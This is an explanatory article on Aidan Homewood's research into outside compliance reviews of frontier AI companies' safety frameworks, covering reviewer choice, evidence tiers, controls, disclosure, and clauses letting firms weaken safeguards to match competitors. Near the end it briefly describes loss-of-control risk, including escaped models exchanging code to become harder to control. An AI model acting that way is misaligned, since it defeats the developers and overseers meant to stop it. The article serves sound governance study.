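# Aidan Homewood on checking whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks

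## Aidan Homewood's work and the case for outside compliance reviews

Aidan Homewood works on AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and other institutions can manage the risks of artificial intelligence. He mainly studies safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies set out how they will keep severe risks from their systems to an acceptable level. He is particularly interested in how outsiders could check that companies follow these policies.

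Homewood has a mathematics degree from Victoria University of Wellington and co-founded an education technology start-up. He also advised New Zealand policymakers on AI and held a fellowship at Pivotal Research in London. These details come from *Aidan Homewood*, his staff page at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. In September 2024 he gave a talk on AI governance at his old university. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *State of Play in AI Governance* described him as an independent researcher who had recently finished the fellowship. He joined GovAI in 2025 as a Research Scholar, a one-year visiting post according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). His staff page still listed that title in May 2026.

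Homewood's three main works are all co-authored. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues for having an independent outside party assess whether a company follows its own framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief he wrote with four GovAI colleagues, raises concerns about policies that let a company weaken its protections because a competitor has released a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) proposes wider audits of AI developers.

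### What a safety framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose systems, began publishing them that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

Most of the twelve frameworks are based on a conditional promise. The company names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will need stronger protections, and tests its models for it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company applies mitigations, measures to lower the risk, or holds the model back if they are not ready.

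Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version METR compared, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that can do this needs a higher standard of protection. Mitigations include securing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere, and limiting what users can get out of the model, for instance by filtering harmful requests. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its "High" threshold, and during development for a model at its "Critical" threshold.

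The frameworks differ more than this outline suggests. METR found that all twelve include mitigations for released models, but only nine include capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to testing models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do. Cohere's framework deals largely with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophes. Complying with a framework therefore means something different at Cohere than at Anthropic, and favourable reviews of both would not show that the two companies had done similar things.

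The number of companies with a framework rose quickly and then levelled off. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Homewood and his co-authors counted 12 published frameworks in May 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave "at least 12" that November, more than double the number at the start of the year. The latest count, in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), is still 12. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

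### Who can see whether a company keeps its promises

Publishing a safety framework does not show that a company follows it. Homewood and colleagues describe the problem as an information asymmetry between the people who implement the framework and nearly everyone else. Those with less information include customers, governments, rival companies, the public and developers who build products on the model. They also include many people inside the company, such as senior managers, board members and staff on other projects, who may see little first-hand of how their colleagues ran a test or secured a server. A director who has to approve a release therefore depends on what those colleagues choose to report.

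Governments have the same difficulty. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach makes sense only if public bodies can also verify what the companies claim.

Outsiders can at least read a company's framework, but the text is a poor standard for judging compliance. The non-profit SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found many commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. The text also keeps changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026.

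Companies do not always point out what they have changed. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions, marked each change that altered what the company had bound itself to do, and checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed it. The companies did not disclose 64% of these changes, if mentioning the topic without saying what had changed or in which direction counts as nondisclosure. If a bare mention counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%, so someone who reads only the announcements will still miss a good deal. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and by the stricter measure companies left these out more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%). A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu adjudicated about a third of the rows, with no second human coder, so the exact percentages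 are somewhat uncertain.

A compliance reviewer has to establish which version of the framework was in force, and when, before checking whether the company followed it. Outsiders can do this from archived copies if they are patient. But they do not have the access needed to check whether the company ran the tests it promised or secured its model weights as it said it would.

### Compliance and adequacy

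Homewood and his co-authors define a third-party compliance review as an independent external party's assessment of whether a company is complying with its safety framework. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company implements it are good enough to manage the risks.

Anthropic's weapons threshold shows the difference. A compliance reviewer would ask whether the company tested the model for this ability when it said it would, and whether the required protections were in place once the model crossed the threshold. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the tests could have missed the ability, whether the protections would stop a determined person, and whether the threshold should be set at help for someone with an undergraduate degree. A company could pass the compliance review and fail the adequacy review, or it could write an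 excellent framework and then ignore it under deadline pressure.

SaferAI's assessment scored the frameworks themselves. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%. A company that fully followed a framework of median quality would still pass an honest compliance review.

The narrower question of compliance is still worth asking because there is no agreement on how much risk from AI is acceptable, and an adequacy reviewer has to take a position on that. A compliance reviewer can start from a standard the company chose for itself, which makes an unfavourable finding hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion. Homewood and his co-authors leave adequacy to separate work. One tool for judging it is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases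 for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which Homewood did not co-write, is GovAI's main paper on the subject.

### Outside reviewers, and the word "audit"

A company could also check its own compliance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a permanent team inside the company could give its leaders evidence-based assurance, meaning justified confidence that a claim is true. An internal team has better access to the company and knows it better. Homewood and his co-authors accept that it could do much the same work as an outside reviewer, and they suggest an internal review as preparation for an external one, so that the company can fix problems first. But they object that outsiders have little reason to believe a company's favourable report on itself. Independent checking was still patchy in July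 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated the companies' frameworks as having "weak teeth", in part because they sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

The paper deliberately uses the term "review" rather than "audit". A compliance review usually concerns a voluntary standard, often one an organisation has set for itself. A compliance audit usually concerns a legal obligation, such as the independent audits the EU's Digital Services Act requires of certain online platforms and search engines. Audits also tend to be more formal and offer a higher level of assurance. The paper is about voluntary reviews, which two companies, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi-based AI company G42, had committed to commissioning in 2025.

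This distinction was clearer in 2025 than it is now. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so in California a company that breaks its own policy may also be breaking the law. Federal arrangements are still voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House commitment to independent audits in September 2026, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The word "audit" is also used more loosely now. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Homewood and his later co-authors use it for any rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims that draws on non-public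 information, whether or not the law requires it.

### What a review is supposed to achieve

Homewood and his co-authors claim that commissioning a review has three benefits for a company. The first is that the company will probably follow its framework more closely, partly because an outsider may notice a lapse that it has overlooked. They also draw on research about auditing and organisations to argue that employees behave differently when they know someone will check their work. They cite Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer (2005) for the finding that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. They cite other studies for the claims that audits make employees more accountable to peers, managers and auditors, and that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

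This is thin support for a claim about frontier AI companies. The paper describes each study in a clause, without giving the size of the effect, and offers no measurement from an AI company. The effect seems most likely to carry over to routine tasks that leave a record. An engineer who knows that a reviewer will ask for the test logs has a good reason to run the test on time and keep the logs. It is much less clear that an expected review would change a chief executive's decision about whether to delay a launch over an ambiguous test result when a competitor is about to release its own model. Those decisions matter most to the risk, and they least resemble the work of an employee preparing for an audit. People who expect a check may also focus on what the reviewer can see and neglect the rest.

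The evidence on candour is mixed, as the paper acknowledges. It lists self-censorship as a challenge for compliance reviews: employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or have a financial stake in the company's success. The paper cites a study by Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues (2021) both as evidence that audits make employees more accountable to auditors and as evidence that fear of retaliation keeps them quiet. These findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the gain in compliance depends heavily on how well the company protects the people a reviewer talks to. The paper calls this gain "likely", which seems fair for the direction of the effect, but nobody yet knows its size.

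The second benefit is assurance for outsiders. Governments and the public get a finding from someone other than the company. Customers who send sensitive data through a model they cannot inspect have some reason to trust it, and the company may earn a better reputation. Homewood and his co-authors also think reviews could be useful to rival companies, since some define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. A company that can see a competitor is actually applying its safety measures may feel less pressure to rush out an untested model.

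That last argument works only if the company fears that its rival isn't following its own framework. If the rival's framework is weak, proof that the rival follows it won't reassure the company, and a rival without a framework has nothing to review. The broader claim about outsiders is stronger, but it holds only if they learn the result of the review.

The third benefit is assurance for people inside the company. The board and senior management would normally receive a detailed report, which they could use to close gaps they might not otherwise have heard about. The paper suggests a similar report for other oversight bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, so that they can consider compliance in their decisions. Ordinary employees could read a lightly redacted version under a non-disclosure agreement, which would tell them far more than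 the public would learn, with less risk of a leak. Without the company publishing anything, a board could learn that its managers had skipped a promised test and act before the model was released.

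## How a compliance review would work

Homewood and colleagues divide a review into six decisions: who conducts it, what evidence the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, what outsiders learn about the result, what the company does after a bad finding, and when reviews take place. They found no practical guidance on how to run one when they wrote the paper. They borrow most of their options from industries where outside checks are routine, such as finance, cloud computing and nuclear power.

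### Choosing the reviewer

The paper considers six kinds of firm and rates each on five criteria.

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management expertise | Compliance review expertise | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
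| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) rate high on everything except AI expertise. They audit almost every large company, including, in 2017, every company in the S&P 500. They also check compliance with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, and they are used to keeping secrets for banks and defence clients. Each has a responsible AI team, but these teams do not usually work on frontier systems. An accountant could confirm that a company had filed a report on a promised bioweapons test but might not be able to tell whether the test was the one the framework called for.

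METR and Apollo Research, evaluation firms that test AI models, know the models and the usual safeguards well, and AI companies already rely on their results. But in 2025 they had never conducted a compliance review and had limited capacity to take on more work. They have already dealt with some of the security arrangements through their existing relationships with AI companies, though paid work for the same client can also create a conflict of interest.

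The other four kinds of firm have narrower uses. Security audit firms such as NCC Group know more about servers than about how a company governs itself. AI audit firms such as Holistic AI mostly check products built on top of models. Consulting firms handle secrets about as well as the Big Four, but rarely offer structured compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviewing people and gathering evidence, and in many countries legal privilege can protect what they find. The paper counts privilege as an advantage, and it is one for the company, but it could also help the company withhold bad findings from everyone else.

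Homewood and colleagues favour combining an accounting firm with an evaluation firm, so that for each criterion at least one of the two rates high. The AI company could hire them separately, hire them as a consortium, or hire the accounting firm and let it subcontract the evaluation firm. Subcontracting is probably the simplest, since the Big Four already bring in specialists this way and the company has to negotiate only one main contract. Any joint arrangement can make it unclear who is responsible if the review misses something.

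The combination looks weaker on sensitive information than the ratings suggest. The firms can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, but one firm's good security does not protect files held by the other. The evaluation firm would probably examine the most sensitive technical material, so its "medium" rating is the main concern. It is also unclear whether the Big Four would want the work, because the market is small and a mistake could hurt their reputation. All of these ratings are the authors' judgments, based on what such firms do elsewhere rather than on a trial.

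### What the reviewer can see

The paper sorts evidence into four tiers. Suppose a company has promised to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it.

Structural sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from management, show how the company intends to govern itself. From the minutes, a reviewer might learn that the board discussed the test before approving the release. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how the company puts its policies into practice. The reviewer could read the test report and check that it was dated before the manager's approval.

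Operational sources show what staff do day to day. The reviewer might interview employees, sit in on meetings or follow a piece of work from start to finish. An engineer might mention that the team tested an earlier version of the model because the final one wasn't ready, which nobody had written down. Technical sources come from the models and the systems around them, and include test results, system logs and tests that the reviewer runs. With these, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the company's own report.

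Each higher tier lets the reviewer reach firmer conclusions but usually exposes more of the company's information. The exposure varies within a tier, however. The authors rate most technical sources as highly confidential, but they class access to a model through its API, the interface that developers use, as public. They also rate inquiries with outsiders, such as asking an expert whether the company really consulted them, as low in confidentiality. A company worried about leaks could allow both and reveal very little.

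The main objection to wider access is that a reviewer could leak what they see or store it carelessly. Model weights are the obvious target for a thief, but even informal knowledge of how a company trains its models would be valuable to a rival or a hostile state. The paper cites Benaroch (2021), which found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The paper does not say how many of these involved reviewers.

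The paper's one example of a reviewer exploiting such access is wrong. Homewood and colleagues write that an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to steal data from the bank Capital One. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* mentions no compliance review and says that Paige Thompson built a tool to scan Amazon accounts for faulty settings. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) adds that she scanned the public-facing part of customers' servers, which did not require a reviewer's access. She was also not an insider at the time. In *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, FBI agent Martini (2019) cited a résumé that put her at the cloud company in 2015–16, about three years before the theft. A reviewer could still abuse their access.

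The paper suggests several ways to reduce the risk. The company can choose what to share, record which files each reviewer opens, and divide the work so that no one reviewer sees everything. It can also keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room and vet reviewers much as it vets new employees. A review may also improve security by finding weaknesses. Private firms routinely review security at banks and cloud providers, and Anthropic already has outside certification for ISO 27001, an information security standard.

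These precedents show that companies with valuable secrets do give outsiders access. They are more persuasive for documents and interviews than for model weights, since Homewood and his co-authors concede that safe access to weights needs further progress in privacy-preserving technology.

### Turning a promise into something a reviewer can check

Grading a company against its framework as written takes the fewest resources. The reviewer marks each commitment as a pass or a fail, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can easily understand the result because it follows the published text. But reviewers might disagree about vague commitments. One of the paper's sample commitments is to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", and one reviewer might accept a single email to one outside expert while another might not. Many real commitments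 are at least this vague.

A second method is to turn the framework into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that change a risk and that a reviewer can check are in place. The company, or a firm it hires, first lists the objectives the company must meet to keep each commitment. It then identifies existing controls that serve each objective, designs new ones where needed, and puts them in place before the review. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and reports any deviations.

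The paper gives a mock example. The objective is that a safety case stays accurate after the company has released the model. Five controls support it, and the reviewer answers yes or no to each:

- Two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- The company reviews its threat model, its account of how the system could cause harm, every quarter.
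- Staff hold a meeting about the safety case after each release.

These are much easier to check than the objective itself. An organisation chart might be enough to confirm that the two monitors exist. The reviewer would want dated records of the quarterly reviews and a list of releases to compare with the meeting notes. So, as Homewood and his co-authors point out, a company that shows only structural evidence gets little from a control framework.

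Random selection can also miss a gap. Suppose one of the five controls is missing and the reviewer tests two at random. Six of the ten possible pairs leave out the missing control, so the reviewer has a 60% chance of missing the gap. Testing three controls would reduce this to 40%.

Suppose there are four such objectives, each with one missing control. If the reviewer tests two controls for each, the chance of missing all four gaps is 0.6^4, or about 13%. The reviewer will probably find at least one gap, but only 1.6 of the four on average. These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises a missing control when testing for it. The paper does not say how many controls a reviewer should test, although the number makes a large difference. Testing a small sample is a reasonable way to catch a company that is careless everywhere, but it could easily miss one serious lapse. It would make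 sense to test every control for the most important objectives.

The third method is to grade how mature the company's processes are. The paper's example is a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At the lowest of five levels, the company makes few forecasts or none. At the second, it has described a process and repeats it, perhaps every quarter. At the third, it follows a fully defined process consistently, and managers use the forecasts in all their decisions about preparedness. The fourth level adds regular outside feedback and records of the forecasts' accuracy, and the fifth requires forecasts as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. Companies often aim for the third level, and a company that reached its target level would count as compliant.

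This method can distinguish a forecast that managers use from one that nobody reads, a difference that a yes/no control might miss. But someone has to define several levels for every process, while a compliance review needs only the level that counts as a pass. Homewood and co-authors conclude that the method probably goes beyond the scope of a compliance review, and they leave it out of their suggested packages.

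Controls have been used for longer in comparable work. Finance and technology companies use them widely, and AI companies already use them for other purposes, such as security certification. Stan reported that the six companies in the White House agreement have also set January dates for control standards.

Writing controls is expensive, and it is only part of the cost of a review. Senior managers have to negotiate the terms, employees have to give interviews, and lawyers may have to supervise what the reviewer reads. The reviewer's fees usually rise with the time the work takes, which can be long if the relevant records are scattered across several teams. Some of these costs stay the same even if the review is narrow, so they could be too much for a small company.

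Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company can reduce the time and cost of a review by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, involving its lawyers early and holding a planning session at the start. It can also run an internal review first or commission a narrower outside one. Most of these measures would save time without weakening the review, but a narrower review saves money by checking less. The paper gives no estimate of the total cost, so it is hard to say which companies could afford which kind of review.

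### Disclosure, delay and timing

After the review, the company has to decide what to tell outsiders. It could say nothing, announce only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned fixes. Saying little has respectable precedents. Technology companies advertise security certificates while sharing the audit reports only under non-disclosure agreements, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews of power plants confidential. Secrecy may also make employees more open with the reviewer.

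An announcement that a review took place gives outsiders almost no assurance, because it need not include the result. A company could fail its review and still truthfully announce that it had undergone one. A summary is more useful, especially if the reviewer writes it, because readers will suspect a company that writes its own of leaving out the worst findings. A detailed report gives the most assurance, although heavy redactions can raise the same suspicion. The company can also share more detail with some audiences than with others, such as by giving a government the detailed findings in confidence and publishing only a summary.

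After a bad finding, the company would also need to decide whether to delay actions such as training a model, using it internally or releasing it to the public. It could carry on as before, wait until it complies in key areas, or wait until it complies in every area. The paper recommends that the company decide before the review which actions it would delay and which areas count as key. One key area might be the process for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

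Delays give the company a reason to fix the problem, but also to do it quickly and badly so that work can resume. Homewood and his co-authors weaken the arrangement by allowing the company to act only on findings it agrees with. Even under the strictest option, they suggest it may want to make sure it agrees before delaying anything. A company should be able to challenge a mistaken finding, but unless someone else settles the dispute, it can avoid a delay by disagreeing.

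Timing affects what the reviewer is likely to find. If a company commissions reviews whenever it likes, it can wait until its record looks good. Regular reviews prevent this, and annual ones are standard in many industries, but employees may behave better only around the expected date. Reviews triggered by events, such as a planned release or a serious incident, prompt that better behaviour when the risk is highest. But companies are likely to resist reviews that could delay a launch, and problems could go unnoticed for a long time between events.

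Anthropic now revises its safety policy so often that an annual review would have to check the company against several versions of it.

### Three packages

Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages of increasing ambition.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
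| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Assessment | Framework as written | Light set of controls | Extensive set of controls |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement that a review took place | Overall result in public; summary for key stakeholders in private | Summary in public; detailed results for key stakeholders in private |
| Response to a bad finding | No delays | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Same, but with more key areas |
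| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Even the comprehensive package involves only an annual review, and it delays actions only for failures in key areas. The authors doubt that more frequent reviews would be worth the extra cost, and they think that requiring compliance in every area would leave a company with very little flexibility. These are also judgments, since no company had tried the packages and there are no results showing how many problems each would find or how much each would cost.

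Homewood and his co-authors think that either of the first two packages is within reach for a leading company's first review. Outsiders would learn very different things from the two. In a minimalist review, an accounting firm with little knowledge of frontier AI would look at organisation charts and board minutes at a time the company chose. The firm might confirm that someone was responsible for testing and that the board had discussed the results. It would be unlikely to discover that the team had tested the wrong copy of the model, and the public might learn only that a review had happened.

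The more ambitious package is the minimum that would give outsiders much reason for confidence. The reviewer could read internal reports, interview staff and test controls, and the company would publish the overall result. A company does not have to adopt a whole package at once, as long as its choices fit together. An evaluation firm, for example, adds little if it can see only structural evidence. If a company eventually wants an extensive set of controls, Homewood and coauthors recommend starting with a light set and adding to it, because this is easier than grading the framework as written and changing methods later.

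## What a finding of compliance can miss

A reviewer can report that a company follows its safety framework when it doesn't. Even a correct finding may mean little if the promises in the framework are vague, or if the framework lets the company weaken its protections.

### Commitments too vague to test

A company can easily keep a promise that permits almost any behaviour. Homewood and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's 2025 policy, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making its final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply with this provision whether or not it consulted any experts.

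Homewood and his co-authors recommend replacing such options with if-then commitments, which specify an action and its trigger. For example, Anthropic might promise to consult two outside biologists whenever a model's test score comes within a set distance of the weapons threshold. A reviewer could then compare the test results with the consultation records. If a promise is still too vague to test, the reviewer can say so in the report and ask the company to define it.

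SaferAI's scoring of twelve frameworks gives some idea of how common the problem is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process, and these four areas count equally. A researcher first scored every framework on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two more researchers then checked the scores for consistency.

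Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Combining every leading practice would score 51%, according to the full paper.

These scores are only indirect evidence of vagueness, because a framework also loses marks for leaving subjects out and the benchmark is deliberately demanding. But the researchers did score "may" below "will", and some detailed results are directly relevant. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used optional language about pausing development. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places, so it was promising less and would have found a review easier to pass.

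SaferAI had its own conflict of interest, since it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Murray also co-wrote the compliance review paper, so the two works are not entirely independent.

Optional wording remains common in newer documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and in it the company again says only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

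Companies avoid precise promises partly because outsiders can see when they break them. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page the lapses it found in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and in October 2024 it extended the testing interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The extension may well have been sensible, but a delay that broke the old policy would comply with the new one, so a reviewer should report changes to the promises alongside the company's record of keeping them.

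### Reviewers and employees with something to lose

The company usually chooses and pays the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors who want to keep a large client may be too generous, especially small firms that get much of their revenue from that client. A firm that also sells the company consulting or model evaluations has even more to lose. Reviewers can also wrongly find that a company broke its promises, which may bring it bad publicity, but the financial pressure favours a positive report. The main check on this pressure is reputation, since a reviewer known for leniency would be less useful to companies that want outsiders to trust them.

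The paper's remedies are to give reviewers enough information, admit where information is lacking, hire more than one firm, and choose firms that sell the company nothing else. The last remedy is hard to combine with the paper's preference for pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. If the company had already paid the evaluation firm to run the tests promised in its framework, that firm would be reviewing its own work, so the company might need to hire a different one for the review.

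Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets strict independence rules for the outside experts who assess the company's Risk Reports, its regular accounts of the dangers its models pose. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, these experts may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They should not come from teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic sets no such rules for the third party that checks its procedural compliance about once a year. Extending them to that reviewer would be an easy improvement.

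Even an independent reviewer relies on employees to be open. Fear of retaliation is one obstacle, and Homewood and his co-authors describe others that are less obvious. They cite Balafoutas and colleagues (2020), who found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could have this effect. Employees may also not know what their confidentiality agreements let them tell a reviewer. Openness also creates a legal risk for the company, because evidence that it knew about a danger and did nothing could help establish negligence.

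Most of the suggested remedies are sensible: anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what employees may disclose. But paying bonuses for compliance could backfire, because an employee who would lose a bonus if the reviewer found a lapse has one more reason to hide it. Rewarding people for reporting problems would be safer.

Few companies' frameworks promise much protection for staff who speak up. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% and Microsoft and xAI 75% for encouraging staff to do so, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. These scores measure written promises, so they don't show whether employees trust the promises enough to speak up.

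### Permission to weaken safeguards

Even if the reviewer is independent, the staff are candid and the commitments are clear, the company may be free to lower its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief that Homewood co-wrote, examines this problem.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, such as a world without AI, the tools available in a particular year, or the company's own previous model. Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, since absolute risk is harder to estimate, but they object to using a competitor's current model as the baseline.

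Safety-critical industries often set absolute limits instead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. European transport regulation does use a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so a company could hardly use it to justify reducing its own precautions because a competitor was less safe.

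Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said plainly that they might lower safeguards if another developer lacked similar ones. Google DeepMind allowed itself to adjust its security levels. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which implies a comparison with other models. Microsoft compared its models with available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon made the weakest reference, comparing its models with "existing tools, such as internet search", which might include other companies' models.

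The companies reasonably argue that if a terrorist can already get the same help from an unprotected model, a second company's safeguards may prevent very little harm. Those safeguards would still take time and money, and they could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that the extra risk from lowering its safeguards in such a case would be "small". It also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

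The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, set stricter conditions for lowering safeguards in response to another developer. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the other developer had a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and then judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they were. These conditions rule out secretly lowering safeguards to the other developer's level, but they depend on judgments that OpenAI may not be able to make reliably.

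### What the company has to know

The company must first decide whether its competitor's model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. If it overestimates the model, it may lower its own safeguards without good reason. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is hard to judge even with full access. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published tests that are incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done some.

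Next, the company must judge the competitor's safeguards. It may underestimate them, because developers keep some protections secret and an outsider using the model will not see them all. Two companies can also achieve similar protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Commercial pressure makes mistakes more likely in both judgments, because a company can save itself work by concluding that its competitor has a capable model and weak safeguards.

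Finally, the company must judge how lowering its safeguards would affect total risk. The argument for matching competitors looks weakest here, although the effect depends on the kind of harm.

For deliberate misuse, the argument assumes that people who want to do harm know about the unprotected model and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues call both assumptions questionable. A would-be attacker may know only the more famous model, or may lack the equipment or skill to run a downloaded one. If the famous model's developer lowers its safeguards, the attacker gets help he would not otherwise have found.

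The argument also assumes that a second unprotected model adds nothing for someone who already has the first, an assumption the brief rates as unlikely. Two models can have different strengths, and an attacker could use one for the steps where the other fails. These ratings are the authors' judgments rather than measurements, but a company would need all three assumptions to hold to claim that misuse risk would stay the same.

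Accidents are a simpler case. A competitor's chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms the people who use it. If another company releases an equally dangerous chatbot to its own customers, more people are exposed, and the first chatbot does nothing to reduce the harm from the second.

The same is true of loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second one could double the probability. They also worry that several escaped models might exchange code or strategies and become harder to control.

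### How standards could fall

Standards can fall quickly if one company abandons its safeguards and others cut theirs to avoid losing business. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than that first company would only partly limit the damage. If every company had the same clause, the rest could all drop to just above the first company's level.

Standards could also fall in small steps. Suppose ten companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The tenth company adds only 0.9 percentage points, slightly less than the first, so each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. If the models tended to fail together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be lower, though a joint failure might be worse.

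This second route is harder to prevent because no single decision looks reckless. It gets worse if each company treats its competitors' latest models as the new baseline. Someone has to add up the risk across the industry, which a reviewer hired to examine one company will not do.

Courts might not accept the argument about small contributions. Williams and colleagues compare the companies to five asbestos mines that each failed to protect the same worker, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No mine could have prevented the illness by acting alone, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A company that had recognised a danger and then weakened its protection could be at particular risk of liability.

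The brief gives no example of a company that has used one of these clauses, so the erosion it describes is a forecast. Williams and colleagues planned further briefs on what industry and governments could do about it, but in June 2026 the web page for GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* showed no later brief in the series.

### Which clauses remain

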